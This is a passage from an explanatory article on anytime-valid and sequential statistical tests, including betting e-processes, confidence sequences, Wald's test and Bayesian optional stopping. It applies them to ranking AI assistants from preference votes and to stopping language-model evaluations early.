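The figure is low because betting both ways and having to learn reduce the gambler's winnings. In the long run, this reduction matters little. Ramdas and Wang simulated 500 normally distributed measurements with a true mean of 0.3. Gamblers who learned the mean, or who spread their money over many possible means, eventually gained at about the same rate as one who knew it. A gambler who wrongly assumed a mean of 0.1 gained more slowly.

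*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies learned stakes to human judgements of two language models. Two gamblers each bet on a different model, with stakes capped so that no vote can bankrupt either. When the estimated win rate is 0.6, the paper's formula gives the same factors of 1.2 and 0.8. The test declares a winner when either gambler's money reaches 1/α. If the models might be exactly equal, a threshold of 2/α keeps the probability of declaring any winner below α.

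All these methods require the gambler to fix the stake before seeing the label. Suppose the gambler looked first and staked a fifth of the money when the vote was for B and nothing when it was for A. Seventeen votes for B would be enough to reach 20. Even if raters had no preference, every project would reject the null hypothesis, after about 34 votes on average.

An ordinary p-value has a subtler form of this problem. It is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Ramdas and Wang explain that 1/p is the payoff of the all-or-nothing bet that turned out best in hindsight. For 62 votes out of 100, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0105, so that bet pays 95, while the gambler who committed in advance to a stake of a fifth has 16.9.

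### Test martingales and e-processes

A test martingale is a running quantity that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected next value equal to its current value if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth is a test martingale when p is exactly 0.5. When p is below 0.5, the expected next value is lower than the current one, which makes the wealth a test supermartingale. Ville's inequality holds for both.

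An e-process satisfies a weaker condition. It is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. The proof of Ville's inequality uses only this condition, so the rule of rejecting at 1/α still applies. The value of an e-process at one stopping time is an e-value.

The weaker condition is useful when a null hypothesis can be true in several ways. Suppose the developer wants to show that B is better than both A and a third assistant, C. The null hypothesis is that B fails to beat at least one of them. One gambler bets on B against A, another bets on B against C, and the developer tracks the smaller wealth. If B is no better than A but much better than C, the null hypothesis is true, but when the second gambler is behind, that gambler's wealth will tend to grow and raise the minimum. So the minimum isn't a supermartingale. But it never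 exceeds the first gambler's wealth, which averages at most 1 whenever the developer stops. The minimum is therefore an e-process, and the developer can declare B better than both when it reaches 20.

These ideas remained a niche until around 2017, according to Ramdas and Grünwald's review. By then, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games. Several groups then developed tests for complicated null hypotheses under different names. Ramdas and Wang recount that they, Grünwald, Shafer and Vovk settled on the term e-value in a 2020 video call.

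### From a test to an interval

The same bets can produce an interval for B's win rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up a separate game against every possible win rate m. Let x be 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A. Each vote multiplies the wealth in game m by

1 + λ(x − m)

where the gambler chooses λ before seeing the vote. If the true win rate is m, then x − m averages zero and the game is fair. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the factors are again 1.2 and 0.8. To guard against win rates on both sides of m, the gambler puts part of the money on a higher rate and the rest on a lower one. The method also works for graded scores between 0 and 1.

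At any time, the developer keeps every value of m for which the gambler's wealth is below 20. These sets, usually intervals, form a 95% confidence sequence. The true win rate can be excluded only if the wealth of the gambler betting against it reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to 5%. So with probability at least 95%, every set in the sequence contains the true win rate.

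With a mixture that gives all win rates equal weight, 62 votes out of 100 give a confidence sequence interval of 46% to 76%, compared with 52% to 72% for the standard fixed-sample interval. At 620 votes out of 1,000, the confidence sequence interval narrows to 56% to 67%.

Donald Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, extended them to many kinds of data without assuming a particular distribution. One of their formulas, rescaled for votes, is

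share of votes for B ± 0.85 √[ (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / n ]

For α = 5%, this gives about ±20 percentage points at 100 votes and ±6.5 at 1,000. The double logarithm is the same slowly growing term that eventually makes z exceed any fixed threshold. The interval accounts for this growth, so the error rate stays under control however long collection continues, while the width still shrinks towards zero. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity matters, because mixtures give tighter intervals.

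They also show that the guarantee holds at times chosen with hindsight. If a manager looks back over the project and reports the interval from when the results looked best, that interval still has at least a 95% probability of being correct, because there is a 95% probability that all the intervals are correct at once.

### What the developer can do along the way

The reason for stopping can be anything that doesn't depend on future votes, such as an empty budget or, as in *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), an order from the boss. There doesn't have to be a stopping plan at all. Ramdas and Wang consider a record of eight coin tosses, all heads except the third. The p-value is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times and 0.078 if it was to stop after five heads in a row, and someone who sees only the data can't tell which plan applies. A gambler who bet a fifth of their money on heads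 each time has 2.87 times their starting money under either plan.

The developer who got 86 votes out of 153 can now buy more labels, provided the stake of a fifth was fixed at the start. The wealth is 2.07, so it has to grow by a factor of about 9.7 to reach 20. If 33 of the next 50 raters choose B, the wealth will be 19.1, just short of that, but with 34 it will be 28.7 and the developer can declare B better.

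In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) use "optional continuation" to mean letting earlier results influence the decision to run a new test. Another team can run the new test with different stakes or raters, and the teams can multiply their e-values as long as the new test uses new votes and the same hypothesis. If two analysts bet on the same votes, they generally can't multiply their e-values, but they can average them using weights chosen beforehand.

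The researcher doesn't have to plan the whole sequence of bets in advance either. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) notes that an honest account of an opportunistic search would normally have to specify what the researcher would have done after every possible result. With betting, the researcher can change direction as long as they place each bet before seeing its outcome and risk only the capital left from earlier bets.

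The developer can also choose the next prompt based on past answers, but the requirements for doing so depend on the null hypothesis. If it is that B is no better than A on any prompt, every bet is fair or worse for the gambler, and the developer can pick prompts freely. Usually, though, the hypothesis is about an average over some mix of prompts. Suppose the intended mix is half poetry and half programming, and B wins 70% of the time on poetry and 30% on programming. B's average win rate is 50%, so there is no overall difference, but if the developer asks only for poetry, the gambler gains an average of 8% per vote.

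Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues solve this by reweighting. They draw each prompt at random with known probabilities, which can depend on past votes, and multiply the wealth by the prompt's share of the intended mix divided by its probability of being drawn. If the developer draws poetry three-quarters of the time, each poetry vote carries an extra factor of 2/3 and each programming vote an extra factor of 2. The average multiplier is then

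0.75 × 2/3 × 1.08 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.92 = 1

so the game is fair again. Every prompt in the mix must keep some chance of being drawn.

### What breaks the guarantee

Dropping labels after seeing them has the same effect as choosing stakes after seeing them. Suppose raters have no preference and someone cleaning the data discards one in ten votes for A because they look careless. B's share of the remaining votes is then 52.6%, and a gambler who adjusts the stakes well will eventually reach 20. A rule that ignores which assistant won, such as excluding raters who fail a check question, is safer, though the conclusion applies only to the raters who pass. Reporting only the best of several batches is no better. Ramdas and Wang point out that no method can correct for such selection using the reported data alone.

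Changing the hypothesis to fit the data is another form of hindsight. If B has no lead overall but a large one on medical questions, the developer can't calculate the wealth on medical questions as though that had been the plan. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* describes a scientist who tests twenty factors at the 5% level and finds one effect, on the last try. Each test is a bet that costs 1 and pays 20 if it finds an effect, so she has only broken even. The developer could have divided the starting money equally among ten topics, but the medical bets alone would then have to multiply their share by 200 to reach 20. If the developer didn't do this, a new gambler can start with 1 and bet on the medical questions still to come.

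A confidence sequence does allow one change of this kind, a change of threshold. A developer who first asked whether B's win rate exceeds 50% can later ask whether it exceeds 55%, because the sequence covers every possible win rate from the start.

The bets also have to be fair given everything the gambler has seen. Votes needn't be independent for this, but long runs from one rater can make the bets unfair. Suppose half of all raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. If each rater judges twenty pairs in a row, a gambler can predict the last nineteen votes from the first and profit, even though the overall win rate is 50%.

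### The average is still biased

A confidence sequence guarantees that its intervals contain the true win rate, not that the observed share of votes is right on average. In Shin and colleagues' example, a project collects votes until the first one for B. If that is the very first vote, the project stops and reports a 100% win rate for B. One vote gives little information, so the confidence sequence with equal weights gives a wide interval, from 2.5% to 100%, which contains the true win rate of 50%.

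The betting test has a milder version of this bias. Reaching a wealth of 20 requires 35 votes for B out of 50 (70%), but only 118 out of 200 (59%). Projects that stop early therefore always report a high share of votes for B. If B's true win rate is 60%, its average share at stopping is about 63%.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest estimating the win rate as the value against which the gambler has earned least. With the equal-weight mixture, that value is the observed win rate, which is biased, so an unbiased estimate still requires new votes.

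## What does such a guarantee cost?

The developer who planned for 153 labels could bet on every vote instead and still stop at 153. But if B's true win rate is 0.6, the chance of finding B better would fall from 80% to about 65%, because the gambler's threshold also has to guard against false positives at every other sample size. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives a similar example with 100 normally distributed measurements. The usual fixed-sample test has 91% power, compared with 79% for a gambler who knows the true mean and 47% for one who has to learn it from the data.

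A developer who can continue past 153 labels recovers the lost power. At a win rate of 0.6, the gambler's wealth is certain to reach 20 eventually, after about 150 labels on average. What the developer gives up therefore depends on the plan they would otherwise have used. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) warns against treating every extra observation as a "cost of anytime validity", since fixed and sequential plans usually guarantee different things.

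### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test. It tracks the same likelihood ratio as the gambler who stakes a fifth, but has two thresholds. The developer declares B better when the ratio rises to U, and drops B when it falls to L.

To set the thresholds, let α be the probability of declaring B better when the win rate is 0.5, and β the probability of dropping B when it is 0.6. A ratio of U means that the votes are U times as probable at 0.6 as at 0.5. Projects therefore end at U about U times as often when 0.6 is true, which gives 1 − β = Uα. The same reasoning for the lower threshold gives β = L(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 20%,

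U = 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 and L = 0.2 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

The upper threshold is 16 and not 20 because projects that the developer drops can't produce false positives later.

The average number of labels follows from the growth rate, which is about 0.0201 per vote at a win rate of 0.6. A whole project therefore adds 0.0201 × E[N] to the logarithm of the ratio on average. The logarithm ends near ln 16 = 2.77 in 80% of projects and near ln 0.21 = −1.56 in the other 20%. Setting the two averages equal gives

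E[N] ≈ (0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56) / 0.0201 ≈ 95

At a win rate of 0.5, the logarithm falls by about 0.0204 per vote, and

E[N] ≈ (0.95 × 1.56 − 0.05 × 2.77) / 0.0204 ≈ 66

The fixed plan takes 153 labels in both cases. Wald's approximation ignores overshoot, so the sequential test's true averages are slightly higher. Individual projects also vary around those averages, and when the win rate is 0.6, nearly one in five takes more than 153 labels.

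Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low takes fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The result applies only when the true win rate is exactly one of the two hypothesized values, here 0.5 and 0.6, so it doesn't cover a win rate of 0.55. In this example the test still does well there, averaging about 106 labels. But with both error rates set to 0.1%, Wald's test would take about 1,170 labels on average at 0.55, more than the 936 in the fixed plan. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* describes how this weakness led Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss to look for the test with the smallest worst-case average. Gary Lorden later found an approximate solution, which runs two one-sided tests at once.

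### A few scheduled looks

Wald's test has no upper limit on the number of labels, which makes it hard to order them in advance. Group-sequential plans do have a limit. The developer schedules a few looks at the data in advance and sets a threshold for each, so that the false-positive rate over all of them is 5%. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall towards the one used for a single test.

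For three equally spaced looks and a one-sided test, Pocock's plan requires z to reach 1.99 each time. O'Brien and Fleming's requires 2.96, then 2.09, then 1.71. A single look requires 1.645. With the running example's error level and 80% power at a win rate of 0.6, the plans compare roughly as follows:

| Plan | Average labels if the win rate is 0.5 | Average labels if it is 0.6 | Maximum labels |
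|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 153 | 153 | 153 |
| Wald's test | 66 | 95 | none |
| Three looks, Pocock | 177 | 123 | 181 |
| Three looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 156 | 128 | 157 |
| Betting a fifth, no limit | usually never stops | about 150 | none |

Unlike the other plans, the betting test always finds B better eventually if the win rate is 0.6. O'Brien and Fleming's plan needs at most four more labels than the fixed plan, and when B is better it saves 25 on average. Pocock's saves slightly more in that case but requires a larger reserve. Neither saves much when raters have no preference, because neither includes a rule for dropping B.

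Both plans assume that the looks take place on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this assumption with alpha spending. The developer chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% the tests may use by the time a given fraction of the labels has arrived. One common function, which behaves like Pocock's plan, allows 2.3% by the time a third of the labels are in and 3.8% by two thirds. Another, which behaves like O'Brien and Fleming's, allows 0.07% and 1.6%. If a delivery is late or large, the developer calculates the threshold for that look from the amount the function allows by then, minus what earlier looks used. The developer has to fix the function and the planned maximum number of labels beforehand, and can change the dates of the looks as long as the results don't influence the change.

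Scheduled looks suit a contract with weekly deliveries and a firm budget. The manager can't act between deliveries, so protection at every vote is unnecessary. As with a single look, though, the developer can't simply add another batch if B ends just short of the threshold. Anytime-valid methods are better for votes that arrive continuously from users, or for a budget that may grow. If stopping early would save nothing, a single look is the best plan. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) notes that confidence sequences give up precision for little benefit when something other than the data fixes the sample size.

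### The price in width

For intervals, the cost has a simple formula. Robbins's normal mixture spreads the gambler's money over many stakes according to a normal distribution. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, write the resulting confidence sequence as

average ± σ √[ (2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²)) × ln( √(nρ² + 1) / α ) ]

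σ is the standard deviation of one observation. For votes it is at most 0.5, and using 0.5 makes the guarantee exact. If σ is estimated from the data instead, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples. Before collection starts, the developer chooses ρ, which determines the sample size at which the interval is tightest.

To compare this with an ordinary interval, let x = nρ² and measure the half-width in standard errors, σ/√n. It becomes

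√[ (1 + 1/x) × ln((x + 1)/α²) ]

This is smallest when x equals ln((x + 1)/α²), which for α = 5% means x ≈ 8.21. The result is √(x + 1) = √9.21, or about 3.04 standard errors. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the confidence sequence is at best about 1.55 times as wide. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so matching the ordinary interval takes 1.55², or about 2.4, times as many labels. With 100 votes, the ordinary interval is ±9.8 percentage points and the confidence sequence is ±15.2. The confidence sequence reaches ±9.8 at about 240 votes.

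The tuning doesn't have to be precise, as long as the developer tunes for a sample size that is too small rather than too large. Howard and colleagues calculate that the half-width is only 3.6 standard errors at a hundred times the tuned sample size, but the same formula gives 8.9 at a hundredth of the tuned size. A team that expects to stop somewhere between 200 and 5,000 votes should therefore tune for a few hundred.

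### Spending the error budget on one endpoint

Much of the power is lost because the guarantee covers sample sizes that the developer may never reach. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) avoids this by fixing the final sample size in advance. After each observation, the analyst calculates how likely the fixed-sample test is to reject at the end if the null hypothesis holds for the remaining data. Suppose B has 62 of the first 100 votes in the 153-label plan. The test will reject if B gets at least 25 of the last 53 votes, and the probability of that is 71% if raters have no preference. The analyst declares B better as soon as this probability passes a preset threshold.

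Early stopping adds some false positives, so Holmes and Walker run the final test at a slightly stricter level (4.75% for an overall level of 5%) and set the threshold by simulation. In their examples, about 2% more observations restore the lost power, and when there is a real effect, the test needs 20% to 25% fewer observations on average. In one simulation, power was 90% for the fixed test, 91% for their test and 44% for a betting test. They say that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test. But their own test depends on the planned endpoint, so the comparison leaves out the betting test's main advantage, which is that collection can continue past that endpoint.

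Some anytime-valid methods are also stricter than they need to be. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* reports that a conservative anytime-valid method produced no false positives in 10,000 simulated evaluations with no true differences between the systems. A developer who had accepted a 5% risk of a false positive would be collecting extra feedback for protection they didn't ask for.

### Savings on real evaluations

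*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) covers surveys in which people choose between described options, such as profiles of asylum seekers, a task that resembles preference labelling. In its simulations with moderate effects and sample sizes, anytime-valid tests often had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and the average saving was frequently above 25%. When the true effect was 25% larger than planned for, the average saving was over 20% of the planned sample. These savings come from pessimistic planning, so a team that guesses the effect correctly should expect to save less.

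Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, replayed records from a public leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. An AI judge scored the answers, so the study used no human labels. Using a Pocock plan, they started with 600 examples and checked the results after every 100 more, up to 14,400. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, those more than two points apart usually needed at most 40% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them, and about 24% of the pairs remained undecided even then. Testing whether a new model was at least two points better than an old one took 63% of the examples on average.

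Arviv and colleagues also report that a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated only 55% of the pairs, against 76% for their method. This shows that 1,200 examples are too few for close pairs. It doesn't show that sequential testing is more efficient, because their method could use twelve times as many examples, and they note that the fixed-sample analysis is more powerful per example. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, likewise finds that close models may need almost the full benchmark.

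Robot testing is closer to human labelling, since each trial takes staff time. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot control programs on five simulated tasks, with up to 200 runs per program and task, and five physical tasks, with up to 50. If a test reached no decision on a task, that task counted as using the full budget of runs. When only success or failure was recorded, sequential tests saved 25% to 36% of the simulated runs and 15% to 25% of the physical ones. With partial credit for completed steps, betting tests saved about 70% of the simulated runs and 43% to 48% of the physical ones.

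The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of test. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the paper's own betting test left three of the five simulated tasks undecided. With partial credit, it left one undecided. Grading the strength of each preference might bring a similar gain, but the test would then apply to the average grade instead of the win rate. If a rater preferred B more often but only mildly, a few strong preferences for A could still make the average favor A.

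### Giving up and running out

A betting test has no natural end when B is no better than A, so the developer needs a rule for giving up, or "stopping for futility". Suppose the developer with the 153-label plan looks after 76 votes and cancels if B has won 37 or fewer. If raters have no preference, this rule ends 45% of projects early and reduces the average to about 118 labels. If B's win rate is 0.6, the rule reduces power by only about half a percentage point.

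The manager may ignore this rule and continue, because the threshold of 87 votes doesn't depend on it. In Wald's test, by contrast, the upper threshold can be as low as 16 only because the developer drops B at 0.21. If the manager keeps collecting past that point, Ville's inequality guarantees only a false-positive rate of at most 1/16, or 6.25%. Anyone who wants the option to continue should use a threshold of 20.

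Giving up on B doesn't show that the two assistants are equally good. To conclude that any difference is too small to matter, the developer has to choose a range of negligible differences beforehand, such as win rates between 45% and 55%, and collect votes until the whole interval lies inside it. Even if the votes split exactly evenly, this takes about 385 votes with an ordinary interval and about 920 with a well-tuned confidence sequence.

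The money often runs out before the result is conclusive. With 86 votes for B out of a planned 153, the developer can report that the test did not show B to be better, and that the 95% interval runs from 48% to 64%. That result is consistent with both no preference and a clear preference for B. The report should also give the win rate that the plan had an 80% chance of detecting, here 0.6, so that readers don't take the failure to detect a smaller difference as evidence against one. The developer may still choose B because it is cheaper to run, but can't cite the test as the reason.

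If the budget runs out before the planned sample is complete, the developer may still be able to finish the test later with new data. Koning and van Meer prove that the probability of a final rejection, calculated under the null hypothesis given the data so far, can serve as the error level for a test on new data. In the project with 62 votes for B out of 100, that probability was 71%. When money becomes available again, the developer can collect 100 new votes in place of the missing 53 and declare B better if at least 48 of them are for B. If raters have no preference, the probability of getting at least 48 is 69%, which is below the allowed 71%, so the false-positive rate of the whole project is no higher than under the original plan.

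## Does a Bayesian analysis remove the problem?

The methods above control how often a procedure goes wrong over many repetitions. A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the claim itself, such as a 97% probability that B is better given the votes so far. It starts from a prior, a distribution that sets how probable each win rate p is before any votes arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution after the votes. With s votes for B and t for A,

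posterior of p ∝ prior of p × p^s × (1 − p)^t

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Many Bayesian statisticians hold that this calculation needs no correction for early looks.

### The stopping rule principle

If the developer decides after every vote whether to buy another, the probability of everything that happened is the probability of the votes multiplied by the probability of the developer's decisions. The decisions depend only on votes already seen, so their probability is the same for every value of p and cancels out of Bayes' rule. After 62 votes for B out of 100, the posterior is the same whether the developer planned 100 votes, ran out of money or stopped because the lead looked good. It would change only if the developer also used information about p that the analysis leaves out, such as a second set of votes that nobody recorded.

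Shaw (2022) calls this the stopping rule principle in *Statistical Inference Lecture Two* and describes it as "nothing short of revolutionary". It follows from the likelihood principle, which Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988) defend at book length in *The Likelihood Principle*. The likelihood principle holds that two sets of data provide the same evidence about p if their probabilities differ only by a factor that doesn't involve p. The eight coin tosses in Ramdas and Wang's example have probability p^7(1 − p) under both stopping plans, yet the two plans give different p-values. Defenders of the likelihood principle see this as a fault in the p-value, which depends on results that could have occurred but didn't.

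In the early 1960s, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage applied the principle even to a researcher who stops only when the data meet a criterion they are sure to meet eventually. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), they wrote that the data mean exactly what they would have meant if the researcher had planned that sample size. A later post on the same blog, *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), objects that ignoring repeated looks at the data makes it easy to find evidence against a true null hypothesis.

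### Four straight wins

Suppose the developer uses a uniform prior, which treats all win rates from 0 to 100% as equally probable, and plans to ship B once the posterior probability that B is better reaches 95%. After n straight votes for B, that probability is 1 − 0.5^(n+1). It is 93.8% after three votes and 96.9% after four, so four straight votes for B are enough to ship it.

If raters have no preference, the first four votes all go to B 6.25% of the time, which already exceeds 5%. An exact calculation gives an 11.1% chance of reaching 95% within ten votes and 16.5% within twenty. With this prior, the posterior probability that B is not better equals the one-sided p-value for the same data plus one extra vote for B. Checking the posterior after every vote is therefore almost the same as checking a p-value each time, and without a limit on the number of votes, the posterior is certain to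 reach 95% eventually even if raters have no preference.

A Bayesian can answer that the uniform prior gives zero probability to exact equality, so the 96.9% does not apply to that case. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true win rates against A spread evenly from 0 to 100%. About 200 of them win their first four votes, and only about six of those 200 are worse than A. A developer who ships all 200 is right 97% of the time, which matches the posterior.

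This agreement is called calibration, and Rouder (2014) tested it by simulation in *Optional stopping*. Half of the simulated experiments had no effect and half had an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Rouder first gave each experiment ten observations. Among those with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. About 58% reached 10 to 1, and the posterior odds still matched the actual ratios.

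Sanborn and Hills, in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, accept that the Bayesian interpretation doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but worry that the choice of rule can make a desired result more likely. Rouder examines a case in which the analyst considers only a small positive effect and an equally small negative one, and the true effect is zero. An experimenter who stops at 10-to-1 odds for the positive effect is then twice as likely to reach those odds as to reach 10-to-1 odds for the negative effect. Rouder replies that the odds are uninformative here because both hypotheses are badly wrong. If a developer thinks A and B may be equal, the analysis should therefore give that possibility some prior probability.

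### When the prior is only a convenience

This kind of calibration holds on average over the prior, so it helps the developer only if the prior resembles the true win rates of the candidates being tested. New versions of an assistant rarely have win rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Suppose half of the candidates have a true win rate of 55% and the other half 45%. Of those that win their first four votes, only 69% are better than A. If the developer checks after every vote, up to twenty votes, 74% of the candidates that reach a 95% posterior are better than A.

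With a fixed sample of 100 votes, the same prior does little harm. B then needs 59 votes to reach a 95% posterior, and a candidate with exactly 59 has a 97% chance of being one of the better ones. Early stopping makes the prior matter more because projects end while there are few votes to outweigh it.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017) make this their central objection in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They repeated Rouder's simulation with a widely used default prior, but fixed the effect size at 0.3 standard deviations instead of drawing it from the prior. With ten observations, the reported odds were roughly right, but when they stopped at 10-to-1 odds or after 25 observations, the reported odds were on average well above the actual odds. Other plausible effect sizes gave similar results.

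De Heide and Grünwald suggest testing whether someone believes a prior by offering a bet on it. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for an unknown proportion, makes a value within one percentage point of 0 or 100% ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use the prior. Jeffreys' prior also changes with the stopping rule, so an analyst who uses it can't treat the rule as irrelevant.

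De Heide and Grünwald don't dispute the principle for someone whose prior expresses real beliefs and doesn't depend on the design. But few analysts are that sure of their prior, and the paper quotes Savage himself on the "aura of vagueness" around such judgements. A developer can check how much the result depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with one concentrated near a 50% win rate. If four straight wins look convincing under one prior and weak under the other, the project has stopped too early.

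### When a Bayes factor is also a bet

The two camps can agree on one number when the null hypothesis is a single value. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis allows several win rates, the analyst averages over them using the prior. For "raters have no preference" (p = 0.5) against a uniform prior over all win rates, the Bayes factor after n votes is

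2^n × s! × t! / (n + 1)!

Four straight wins give a Bayes factor of 16/5, or 3.2, and 62 votes for B out of 100 give 2.2. These equal the winnings of the gambler who adds one imaginary vote for each side before estimating the win rate. The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio with a single distribution in the denominator. Polson and colleagues prove that such a ratio is an e-process, so the gambler's threshold of 20 for a 5% error level also applies to the Bayes factor. A Bayesian who began with even odds would interpret a Bayes factor of 20 as a 95% probability that raters have a preference. Reaching 20 at 100 votes takes at least 66 votes for one side.

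If we assume that one assistant is better and use a uniform prior, the same 62 votes out of 100 give a 99% posterior probability that it is B. But the evidence that there is any preference is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.2.

The agreement can break down when the null hypothesis covers a range of win rates. Suppose the developer splits the uniform prior into "B is better" and "B is not better". If B wins the first four votes, the Bayes factor is 31. An e-process would reach 31 in at most 3.2% of projects under any win rate in the null hypothesis, but at a win rate of 50%, B wins the first four votes 6.25% of the time, which already exceeds that limit. This Bayes factor limits errors only on average over the win rates below 50%. To limit them at each of those win rates, the developer can divide by the probability of the votes at exactly 50% instead of their average probability under the null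 hypothesis. The result after four wins is then 6.2 instead of 31.

According to de Heide and Grünwald, the default Bayes factors for t-tests, regression and comparisons of several means keep their false-positive guarantee under optional stopping, but those for contingency tables do not. Software for Bayesian testing doesn't always make this difference visible. Contingency table tests check, for example, whether two groups of people vote differently, so a developer would use one to find out whether experts and ordinary users differ in how often they prefer B.

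### Stopping on precision

A developer can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever assistant is ahead. With a uniform prior and a 97% credible interval (a range that contains the win rate with 97% posterior probability), narrowing the interval to five percentage points takes about 1,880 votes if the votes split evenly and about 1,810 if 60% go to B. The sample size hardly depends on the result, and it wouldn't change if the labels A and B were swapped.

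High shares are only very weakly linked to small samples here, so the reported share has little bias. For a true win rate p and an average sample size N, the bias is roughly (2p − 1)/N, or about 0.01 percentage points at 60%. The developer who stops after four straight wins, by contrast, reports a win rate of 100%. But this protection disappears if the developer also stops as soon as the interval excludes 50%, because the decision to stop then depends on the result again.

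Stopping at a target precision is less neutral for success rates near 0 or 100%. With the same prior and target width, an evaluation stops if the first 68 attempts all fail. About half of the evaluations of a model that succeeds 1% of the time would therefore end without a single success. This matters in safety testing, where an evaluator may want to know whether a model can do something dangerous even once.

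*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that applies precision-based stopping to tests of language models. In these tests, an evaluator runs a model several times on each of many questions. By default, optstop stops testing a model on a task when the 97% credible interval for the model's average score is narrower than five percentage points. A similar rule ends repeated runs of a single question. A fallback rule can end collection if the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the target width.

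For right-or-wrong answers, the interval comes from a hierarchical model, which estimates the questions' success rates together:

log-odds of success on question i = μ + σ × zᵢ

Here μ is the typical level for the task, σ measures how much questions differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable for each question. The model pulls the estimate for a question with few runs towards the average of the others. The stopping rule uses the interval for the average success rate over the questions.

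When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In the simple example above, this raises the required run of failures from 68 to 348, which a model with a 1% success rate would produce only about 3% of the time. Pilditch tested the adjustment on synthetic data with a true rate of 0.65%. The program stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% when the adjustment was off, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. However, Pilditch set the adjustment to apply below 10% in this test. At the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

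### What the tests of optstop measured

The main test covered three kinds of score at low, middle and high performance, for nine settings in all. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten runs per question. Pilditch ran all roughly 2,000 trials in each setting, then worked out where optstop would have stopped and compared the score at that point with the score from the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1.

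| Kind of score | Trials removed | Average difference from the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Ordered grades | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, the program would have removed 81% of trials on average, and its score would have differed from the full run's by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The full run includes the early trials and has errors of its own, so these differences show how little the remaining trials changed the score but don't measure how far either score was from the truth.

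The appendices don't settle that question either, because Pilditch did not measure how often the intervals contain a known true value when optstop decides when to stop. In one check, Pilditch reshuffled the questions 15 times in each setting. For the right-or-wrong and continuous scores, all 90 intervals contained the full-run estimate, but that estimate came from the same data. A separate simulation of right-or-wrong scores used known true values, but with fixed sample sizes. Excluding success rates of exactly 0 or 100%, its 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

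Pilditch attributes the shortfall to limited samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population average. The second reason appears to explain nearly all of it. The interval describes the average over the questions tested, but the simulation compared it with the average over the population those questions came from. The choice of questions and the randomness of repeated answers contribute equally to the error there. An interval that allows only for the randomness of answers is too narrow by a factor of √2, which would reduce 94% coverage to about 82%.

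### From repeated runs to human labels

Pilditch did not test optstop on human labels. The width rule would work for them, but the savings may not carry over. GPT-4o scored near 50% on difficult science questions and needed 815 of 1,980 trials, whereas a win rate near 50% takes about 1,880 votes if each vote is on a different prompt. When a model answers a question the same way almost every time, few repeats of that question are needed, but a project with one vote per prompt has no repeats to cut.

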